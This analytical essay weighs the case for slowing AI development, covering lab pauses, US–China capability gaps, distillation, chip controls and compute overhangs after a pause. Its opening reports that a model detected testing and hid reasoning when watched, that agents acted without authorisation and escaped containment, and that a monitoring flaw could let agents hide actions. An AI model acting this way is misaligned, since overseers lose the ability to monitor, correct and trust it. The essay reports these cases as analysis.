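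OpenAI is the clearest mixed case. It paused twice, publicised its failures and contacted more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it also released Astra despite unsettling test results. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe. Separately, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

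OpenAI's pauses followed escapes, so they suggest both that the company takes danger seriously and that its earlier precautions were inadequate. The number of pauses is a poor measure of carefulness, because a rival that never paused might be reckless or might have had better containment from the start.

Anthropic's delay seems more like a sign of care, since no incident forced it. But the company found 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei says this number is typical of what AI-assisted searches find across the industry. If so, companies that have searched less thoroughly may have just as many issues and know about fewer of them. Mowshowitz thinks that, overall, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

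Outside scrutiny is uneven in the same way. METR studied Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and its findings about OpenAI came from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Companies that let reviewers in will have more known weaknesses than those that don't, so counting published flaws would penalise openness. Ratings of safety policies avoid that problem, but they can't show how a company would behave if it were close to building superintelligence and a competitor were a few weeks behind.

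The companies also know little about each other. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell whether a rival that took the lead during a pause would be more or less careful than itself.

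## Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to an authoritarian state

When one American AI company holds back, another American company usually gains, but politicians worry more about China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for their creations but thought it important to stay ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has put the lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

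For a lost lead to become an existential catastrophe, four things have to happen:

1. A democracy slows its AI development.
2. An authoritarian rival does not.
3. The rival overtakes.
4. The rival turns its lead into lasting domination, severe enough to ruin humanity's prospects for good.

China might overtake the United States even without an American slowdown, so only the probability that a slowdown would add counts against restraint. The United States has hardly slowed down yet. Individual companies have delayed some work by weeks or months while their American competitors carried on, which can't have changed the national lead much. A national slowdown would probably need a law, or at least an agreement that most of the leading companies kept.

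### How far behind Chinese developers are

The usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI is how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates this with an index that combines many tests. Epoch also compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

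The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also made an estimate, NDTV reports. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers tests by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based its estimate on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

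| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
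| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |

Some of the groups measuring the gap have a stake in the result. Mozilla promotes open models, and The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. The groups also disagree about the trend. CAISI found the gap widening at about the time the British institute found it narrowing, while the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed little change. The gap may have grown since then. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that it could reach nine months. The best public American model then scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

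Other figures suggest a much closer race. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, and Qi cites one of 2.7% from Stanford University. These are gaps in test scores, which are a poor guide to how far ahead the US is in time. If all the leading models score close to the maximum, a few points may represent many months of work.

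Dating models by their public release probably makes the American lead look too short. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It suggests adding about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of an average lead of seven months.

All these measurements are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking question of how long the side that is behind will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap would matter more if the United States slowed down, and test scores don't measure it.

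### Why followers may slow when the leader does

A slowdown in American AI development would also slow China, according to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, though critics of a slowdown usually assume that China would keep its pace. The analysis argues that Chinese developers benefit from following close behind American ones, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding in another rider's wake. Followers can buy training data and practice environments more cheaply a few months later, learn which research ideas worked, or steal secrets. They can also distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

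Distillation is happening on a large scale. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation can greatly improve narrow skills. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, that model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

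The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, estimates that distillation cuts America's lead over China by about six and a half months, although the evidence is scarce. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months without distillation. ChinaTalk allows a little more for other ways of drawing on American work. It concludes that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on that work.

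These estimates also suggest how long the United States could slow down before losing its lead. Let L be the gap in months and s the speed of American progress as a fraction of its normal speed. If China keeps its usual pace, it draws level after

L / (1 − s) months.

People who fear that a slowdown would hand China the lead are in effect setting L at 6.5, which assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on copying. If copying can bring Chinese developers up to the American frontier but not past it, they overtake only when they would have done so with their own resources alone, so L is 13.

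| American progress | China overtakes, if its pace doesn't depend on copying | China overtakes, if copying only helps it draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | after 6.5 months | after 13 months |
| Half its normal speed | after 13 months | after 26 months |
| Three-quarters of its normal speed | after 26 months | after 52 months |

This extrapolates from IFP's estimate and assumes that Chinese computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. Even so, it gives Johnson's argument a good deal of support. If the United States stopped completely and China carried on, the United States would lose its lead in about a year under either assumption. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would therefore be very risky for the United States to attempt alone. Under either assumption, the United States would keep its lead after a three-month stop or after two years at three-quarters speed.

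Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and wants to make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian sees anxiety about losing to China as a bigger obstacle to slowing down than the measured gap, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI unless Americans deal with that anxiety.

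### Limiting computing power or delaying releases

Few proposals would stop American progress outright. ChinaTalk examines two milder ones. Under the first, the government or the companies would limit inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. The author expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

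IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of that. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so halving American computing power would shorten the underlying 13-month lead by a quarter, or about three and a quarter months. The effect on the actual lead depends on copying. If Chinese developers still recovered half of the underlying lead, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five. If they still recovered a full six and a half months, it would fall to about three. The loss would be one-time, as long as American computing power then kept growing at its usual rate.

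It is uncertain how many months of lead an advantage in computing power provides. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a tenfold advantage at one to two years, while IFP's figures imply just under 11 months. Typical safety rules use far less than half of a company's computing power. The essay concludes that their effect on the race is too small to matter, and that it is unclear which side they would help.

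Under ChinaTalk's second proposal, companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it, so Chinese developers wait longer for something to copy. If copying saves them about six months and American companies hold their models back for another six months, the balance may hardly change, and the true American lead might even grow.

Delaying a model's release, as companies did in 2026, hardly slows development. If the main danger is an AI system that escapes during training or internal use, the delay does little to reduce it. Limiting the inputs to AI development uses up more of the lead than delaying releases does, but it also does more to slow the approach to superintelligence.

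### Chips, theft and algorithms

American companies are trying to cut off distillation, which complicates the argument. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Other developers can also still learn from a coding model's actions, which stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

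If the crackdown works, the measured gap might grow from about seven months towards 13. That would leave less room for an American slowdown than it seems to, because a Chinese developer that no longer relies on American models would not slow down when they stop improving. In the calculation above, China would still overtake the United States 13 months after a complete American stop, so the crackdown would mainly prevent China from catching up sooner.

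It might even make China a stronger competitor in the long run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make Claude hard to surpass. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that developers with little computing power will innovate faster than richer rivals. Testing new methods also takes computing power, and American companies can pay for the best researchers.

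Theft is a more serious problem for release delays. If China stole the parameters of an unreleased American model, it would reach the frontier at once, however long the public release was delayed. It would still need its own research and chips to go further, but the stolen model could help with the research.

Algorithms also improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14. At that rate, a rival with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years through better algorithms alone. A rival with one-sixteenth would take 32 months, with a range of 20 to 56. Progress might be slower if the leader stopped publishing and selling new models, or faster if AI took over more of the research.

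That is longer than the 13 months in the table because it holds the rival's computing power fixed. Chip controls could therefore add more time than any plausible widening of today's lead. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China rents nearly a quarter of its computing power from abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. If China lost both sources, American companies could give up about 45% of their own computing power without changing the ratio between the two countries.

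The controls are already having some effect. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. But the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find new places to rent. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks. Epoch AI thinks the gap in AI capabilities is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese companies may make far better chips.

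Qian finds that three other advantages often credited to China would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is little use without advanced chips. It has plenty of talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Its advantage in data is doubtful because developers in both countries train on much the same internet data and increasingly rely on specialised data, and China's industry for supplying specialised data is young.

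### How China has responded

Chinese officials and researchers have mostly rejected calls to slow down. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded in September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Qi's article in the state-run Global Times quotes analysts who see the American debate as an attempt to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

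Anthropic and OpenAI have since paused or delayed some of their work, so Ma was at least partly wrong. But Chinese suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in his essay. Those measures would give the United States more time to slow down, but they make a proposal for joint restraint look like a plan to keep China behind.

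The reaction was similar at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay. The Free Press Journal reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the audience that "development is paramount". He would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what worries many supporters of a slowdown. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and market forces, and wanted incident reporting to be mandatory.

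The two governments may have a channel for such ideas. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. Its status is now unclear. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Neither side has agreed to limit its most advanced AI.

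China might nevertheless be less eager to exploit an American slowdown than critics assume. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to stay a year or two behind in models while putting AI to use faster in factories, robots and weapons, and its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that the idea of a race oversimplifies what each country wants. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible is less likely to rush to build it, but it also has little reason to sign an agreement against it.

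Beijing may take the danger more seriously once a Chinese company matches Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed US officials. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether Xi would then license such models, lock them down or leave them alone. Trivium China, a policy consultancy, has discussed reports that the commerce ministry is talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controlling exports of model weights. Such controls might limit foreign access to the models without slowing their development.

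The evidence about safety at Chinese AI companies is thin, and much of it comes from their competitors. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. Most of these companies also publish their best models' weights, which they cannot recall if a problem appears. China has no comprehensive AI law, though it has rules on generative AI and deepfakes and says it is speeding up work on a wider law. This suggests that a Chinese lead would make misuse harder to control. It is weak evidence on whether Chinese developers would be worse than American ones at aligning a superintelligence. American developers' own systems repeatedly reached places they were not supposed to in 2026.

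### From a lead to permanent domination

American officials can oppose a slowdown without believing it would lead to permanent dictatorship. Sacks defined winning the race as the United States remaining the dominant power of the 21st century, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. These are legitimate concerns for a government, but a century with China as the strongest country would leave humanity's long-term prospects largely intact, unless its power became both extreme and permanent.

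Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* suggests how a lead might upset the balance of power. If the best AI could break into anything a weaker AI defended, the country that had it could wipe out another country's bank accounts. The victim could not hack back, and nuclear retaliation would be disproportionate. Chan, a specialist who testified to Congress in April 2026, said China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. Carlsmith thinks authoritarian countries with a large enough advantage could, at the extreme, achieve permanent military and economic dominance.

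A dictatorship with superintelligence might last much longer than earlier ones. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI did that work and reliably obeyed the rulers, a popular revolt or a mutiny would be far less likely to succeed. With no strong foreign rival left, the regime might not fall to an outside power either.

A Chinese lead of a few months would be decisive only if China could use it before others caught up. American companies would have far more computing power than the Chinese companies ahead of them, and they could copy Chinese advances as Chinese companies now copy theirs. Copying would be very easy if China kept publishing its best models. AI that improves itself might turn a short lead into a long one, but Epoch AI expects that effect to favour whoever can run the most AI systems as researchers, currently the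 Americans. Anthropic imagines two outcomes for 2028, one of which is a commanding democratic lead. Even in the other, which it wants to avoid, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier but has no decisive lead.

A regime also needs a superintelligence that obeys it. If the system were misaligned, it would matter little which government had built it. In Carlsmith's example, a rival that rushed to build superintelligence first would face a 60% chance of extinction, which leaves at most a 40% chance of domination. But this reply weakens as safety research succeeds. If alignment turned out to be easy, or a slowdown made it possible, it would matter much more who controlled the system.

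Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of authoritarian rule. He suggests that some doubt permanent authoritarianism could be nearly as bad as extinction, some doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, and some hesitate to admit that a race could matter because saying so might encourage one. The fear of encouraging a race is a reason to be careful in public, but it isn't evidence about how likely domination is. Racing is still dangerous, because haste by either country raises the risk of misalignment for both. If the incentives resemble a stag hunt, in which each country would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too, mistrust alone can keep them racing.

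In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, keep key resources from its adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, likewise suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The blog Noahpinion also argues that China is more likely to cooperate if it is well behind. So far, though, Chinese commentators have treated American efforts to widen the lead as a reason for distrust.

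A democracy that won the AI race could also abuse its power. Carlsmith counts military dominance by a single country or coalition, "even a democratic one", among his central worries. An authoritarian lead is worse in expectation because elections and courts restrain a democracy's leaders at home. But they give little protection to foreigners, and a government with overwhelming military power might not respect elections and courts for long.

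The amount of safety a slowdown must add to justify the risk of Chinese domination depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that China refuses to slow down, a 25% chance that it then takes the lead, and a 10% chance that its lead results in lasting domination. The slowdown would add two percentage points to the risk of domination. If domination were as bad as extinction, the slowdown would have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than two percentage points to be justified. If domination were half as bad, the reduction would have to be more than one point.

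If the United States alone stopped for three years, the chance of China overtaking it might rise from 25% to 90%, and the added risk to 7.2%. With a transition risk of 20%, the stop would then have to remove more than a third of that risk, instead of a tenth, to reduce risk overall. It would also be less likely to remove that much, because once China was ahead, Chinese developers would probably build the first superintelligence, and American safety research would help only if they used it.

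## Whether a pause makes later progress more abrupt

If every leading American and Chinese developer stopped for three years, none would overtake the others. When the pause ended, however, they would have better chips, better algorithms and more money than when they stopped. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously therefore oppose a pause, fearing that it would replace steady progress with a standstill followed by a sudden jump.

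### How a backlog builds up

Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size. Chip makers keep improving their products, and cloud companies keep buying them to run the AI that people already use, which creates a hardware overhang. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and they test these methods on models small enough to be legal, which creates an algorithmic overhang. Companies also accumulate money they would have spent on larger runs, so there is an investment overhang. When governments lift the limit, a company can use the additional chips, better methods and unspent money in a single run, and the new model may be far more capable than any before it.

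Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes how a six-month pause would make later progress more abrupt. Algorithms would improve slightly more slowly during the pause and hardware would improve as fast as ever, so progress would come in "one giant jump" at the end. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for such a pause, even though many participants had signed an open letter asking for one.

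A jump may be more dangerous than steady growth because developers learn from each generation of AI before they build the next. They find its faults, correct them and use the tested model to help check its successor. If one generation is far more capable than the last, they have less time for this, and a mistake may be impossible to correct. Belrose, who took part in the debate, attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to abrupt takeoff. A jump also gives everyone else less time to adapt. Banks and hospitals, for instance, might face new kinds of cyberattack before they had dealt with the old ones.

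One developer might also end up far ahead of the rest. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level of performance, and also lets each developer reach a higher level than before, so the biggest investors can keep their advantage. A cap on the size of training runs holds back the second effect but not the first. After a long pause, many developers might be able to match the old frontier, while the few with the most chips could quickly go far beyond it.

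According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if either governments lift it suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can get most of the way back to where it would have been without the limit.

### How large the jump would be

Suppose that each year a dollar buys h times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that computing power a times as effective. After a pause of n years, the same training budget achieves

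(h × a)^n

times as much as before. If h is 1.35 and a is 3, a three-year pause produces a jump of about 66-fold. If algorithmic research stops too, only the hardware improves, and the jump is about 2.5-fold.

Recent estimates for hardware are close to that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses about 1.3, which would make the hardware-only jump 2.2-fold. Estimates for algorithms vary much more:

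- The computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.69-fold gain a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3.
- The cost of running open-weight models at a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.22-fold a year, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. The range is 1.54 to 6.75.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold gain a year.
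- *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis based on the AI Futures Project's model, puts current software progress at perhaps tenfold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, comparing models across many tests. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

A 43-fold increase in effective computing power is hard to interpret by itself, so the table also converts each jump into months of normal progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by a 2.69-fold yearly gain from algorithms makes normal progress about 13-fold a year.

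| Yearly gain from algorithms | Jump after three years, same budget | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 8-fold | 12 months |
| 2.69-fold | 43-fold | 17 months |
| 3.22-fold | 73-fold | 19 months |
| 6.75-fold | 680-fold | 22 months |
| 10-fold | 2,200-fold | 24 months |

The largest jump in the table is more than 250 times the smallest, but normal progress would take only twice as long to produce it. Faster algorithmic progress makes the backlog bigger, but it also means that developers would have made the same gains sooner without a pause. At the 2.69-fold rate, the jump equals the progress normally made in about half the length of the pause, however long the pause lasts. A six-month pause would store up nearly three months of progress. If algorithmic research stopped as well, a three-year pause would store up less than four months of progress.

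On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so 17 months of progress is about 0.8 units. That would be a big change to absorb at once, though the AI industry made a slightly bigger one, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5, during normal development.

The investment overhang could make the jump larger. If developers trained on as much computing power as they would have used without a pause as soon as the pause ended, effective computing power would rise about 2,400-fold, and all three years of progress would come at once. Cheaper hardware would supply only a small part of that increase, so the budget for a single training run would have to rise about 57-fold. A company might cover part of this by reassigning chips it had bought to serve customers, since those chips can also train models.

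Even with the money and chips available, training a large model takes months, so the jump after a pause would not be instantaneous. Capability would also keep rising during the pause. Developers can improve existing models with further training, better tools and more computing power for each answer, and a cap on large training runs might allow all of these. Each such improvement reduces the backlog that remains when the pause ends.

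### Whether algorithms improve without large training runs

Most of the jump in the table comes from algorithms, assuming they keep improving at their usual rate while large training runs are banned. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence against this assumption. It argues that just two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale, so the measured rate may reflect growing computing budgets more than a steady supply of new ideas.

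On that view, a cap on training would stop much of what counts as algorithmic progress. But some of the gain would return as soon as the cap was lifted, because known methods would help more in larger models. The backlog might therefore be smaller than 43-fold when measured on small models, but larger once developers scaled up.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that spending on computing power leads to better algorithms. In its model, the length of task that AI can complete therefore grows more slowly when computing power does. The paper also assumes that software alone cannot drive a runaway process.

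*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each one took to develop. Among those that took a lot, the amount doubled every year. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore rule out more of this work over time, but Barnett doubts that such caps alone would stop algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Better algorithms accounted for much of the difference, but the most valuable of them work best at large scale.

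The past rate could also be too low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* suggests that once AI can fully automate its own development, it might produce far more advanced systems within months, even on a fixed supply of chips. If a pause banned large training runs but let automated research continue, the backlog could grow much faster than in the table. But this process would make progress abrupt even without a pause, so the pause would cause only part of the abruptness.

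### How soon a smaller developer reaches the paused frontier

A cap on training runs has to cope with algorithmic progress for another reason. If the leaders stop and someone with fewer chips carries on, better algorithms gradually make up for the missing hardware. A developer with a fraction f of the leader's computing power reaches the paused frontier after

ln(1/f) / ln(a) years.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses this method to get the earlier estimate of a little over two years for a developer with 10% of the leader's computing power. With 1%, he gets about four and a half years. The table repeats the calculation with the newer rates.

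| Yearly gain from algorithms | With 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 5.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 2.69-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 3.22-fold | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 6.75-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

These times assume that the smaller developer gets no more computing power. If it kept its budget constant and bought better chips as they appeared, then at the 2.69-fold rate it would catch up in 1.8 years from 10%, or 3.7 years from 1%. If its computing power grew fivefold a year, as the leaders' used to, it would catch up in about 11 months from 10%, or 21 months from 1%.

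However, the calculation assumes that the smaller developer gets every algorithmic improvement at the industry's usual rate. Carlsmith expects that rate to fall during a pause that reduces work on AI and the computing power available for experiments. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of its usual computing power would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The company would have less computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for final training runs. Better algorithms would help only with later training, because they do not upgrade a model that the company has already trained.

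A developer with 10% of the leader's computing power would take very roughly six years to close the gap, instead of one, if it had to make all its own discoveries and progressed at a sixth of the tenfold yearly rate. But Epoch AI lists three ways for such developers to catch up, and two are kinds of copying that Chinese companies already use. Both still work when the leaders have stopped advancing, because the developer only needs to reach a frontier that already exists.

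Carlsmith proposes tightening the limit on training over time to offset improvements in algorithms. If algorithms became 2.69 times more efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the permitted computing power by about 63% a year to hold capability steady. After three years, the limit would be about 5% of the original. This would stop new methods from pushing legal models past the frontier, but it would also enlarge the backlog, because the gap between what was possible and what was legal would widen faster.

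### Precedents in other technologies

If pauses usually lead to a burst of catching up, there should be examples in other technologies. The best evidence comes from a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from AI Impacts' case studies and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The search was for cases where something outside the technology interrupted a clear trend, followed by rapid growth back towards that trend as improved inputs became available.

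The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and barely resumed until 1963. During those years, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again. Few people were trying to build the world's fastest car, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

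On a graph, optical cables look even more like an overhang, because progress paused and then returned to its trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, as the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. The end of alcohol prohibition in the United States would be a good test, because distilling continued abroad and industrial methods improved during the ban. Good data on production costs before and after the ban do not seem to exist, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

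Readers of the search also suggested the naval limits that the great powers agreed to in Washington in 1922, which lapsed in 1936. The treaty restricted battleships while aircraft and the methods of flying them from ships kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. If an escort carrier counts as 30% of a large one, the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold by 1945. Total naval tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

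This is weak evidence. The tonnage figures mix warships with support vessels and ships in reserve, and some appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even taken at face value, they show a surge in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers, several of which had signed the same treaty. More importantly, the United States built the carriers because it was at war, and it would have built a great many in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. A navy's growth depends mostly on how much the country decides to spend on it.

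Several things may explain the shortage of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, so developers don't get the chance to use everything they have stored up. Investors and skilled workers go elsewhere during a ban and may be slow to return. A ban can also reduce demand for the inputs. Racing cars use very few of the world's jet engines, so a break in racing had no effect on engine development. But AI is one of the main uses of advanced graphics chips and the only use of some other chips. If companies expected no large training runs for ten years, chip makers would invest less.

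The last reason depends on what the pause forbids and how long it lasts. Under a cap on large training runs, companies would still need chips to serve customers, and that demand could keep growing. A pause of a year or two might end before chip makers changed plans they had made long in advance.

The search is good evidence that catch-up growth is not a general law of technology. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after an AI pause, because hardly any of the technologies in the graphs had a comparable pause. If only a handful did, and one of them showed a partial burst, there are too few cases to estimate how often a burst follows a pause.

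### A model in which less restraint speeds up takeoff

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed threshold, so if developers have relied less on one by then, they must have relied more on the others. Any policy that reduces one overhang at the start of takeoff therefore increases another.

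The software overhang matters most in this model because it is the largest and AI researchers can use it up the fastest. Their speed depends on how many of them there are. Once a company has trained an AI, it can run many copies on the same chips. In the model, a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies, because the company also trains a larger AI. Diminishing returns reduce the gain further.

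In the model, tripling how fast investment grows before takeoff raises the fastest rate of progress from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) a year. Nearly all of this effect comes from assuming that extra investment also means extra AI researchers. Without that assumption, the rate rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily, calls the numbers much more illustrative than predictive, and warns that the work may be wrong in important ways.

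The simulation covers faster investment, and the author infers that pausing software research would have a similar effect because it would also leave more of the software overhang unused when takeoff began. That is reasonable for a ban on algorithmic research during which spending continues to rise. But the most commonly proposed pause is a cap on the size of training runs. If that cap held while algorithmic research continued, developers would use up more of the software overhang before takeoff and have less computing power in each run. In the model, takeoff would then be slower.

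This would last only as long as the cap did. If developers reached the threshold through better algorithms while the cap was still in force, there might never be a sudden release. If governments removed the cap just before that point, investment would surge when the threshold was already close, which is roughly the case that looks dangerous in the simulation.

### More time against a steeper climb

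Critics of the overhang argument reply that even if progress caught up completely with the old trend, no level of capability would arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. So a pause could make AI more dangerous through abruptness only if the faster progress afterward did more harm than the added time did good.

The reply is correct as long as the pause does not raise the trend itself, which might happen if new companies used the time to reach the frontier and then joined the race. But the reply does not establish how useful the added time would be. A year spent with today's AI may teach researchers less about dangerous AI than a year spent with systems that are nearly dangerous.

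The following example quantifies that trade-off. It measures capability in months of normal progress from the start of a three-year pause, and a system counts as "late" if it is within 12 months of the dangerous level. The example assumes that a complete catch-up takes a year. For a partial catch-up, it assumes that developers make the 17 months of progress calculated above within six months and then continue at the normal rate.

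| Catch-up | Dangerous level | Delay | Extra time with earlier systems | Lost time with late systems | Break-even value of a late month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 17 months ahead | 25 months | 33 months | 8 months | 4.2 earlier months |
| Partial | 36 months ahead | 25 months | 25 months | None | None |
| Complete | 36 months ahead | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 2 earlier months |
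| Complete | 48 months ahead | None | 9 months | 9 months | 1 earlier month |

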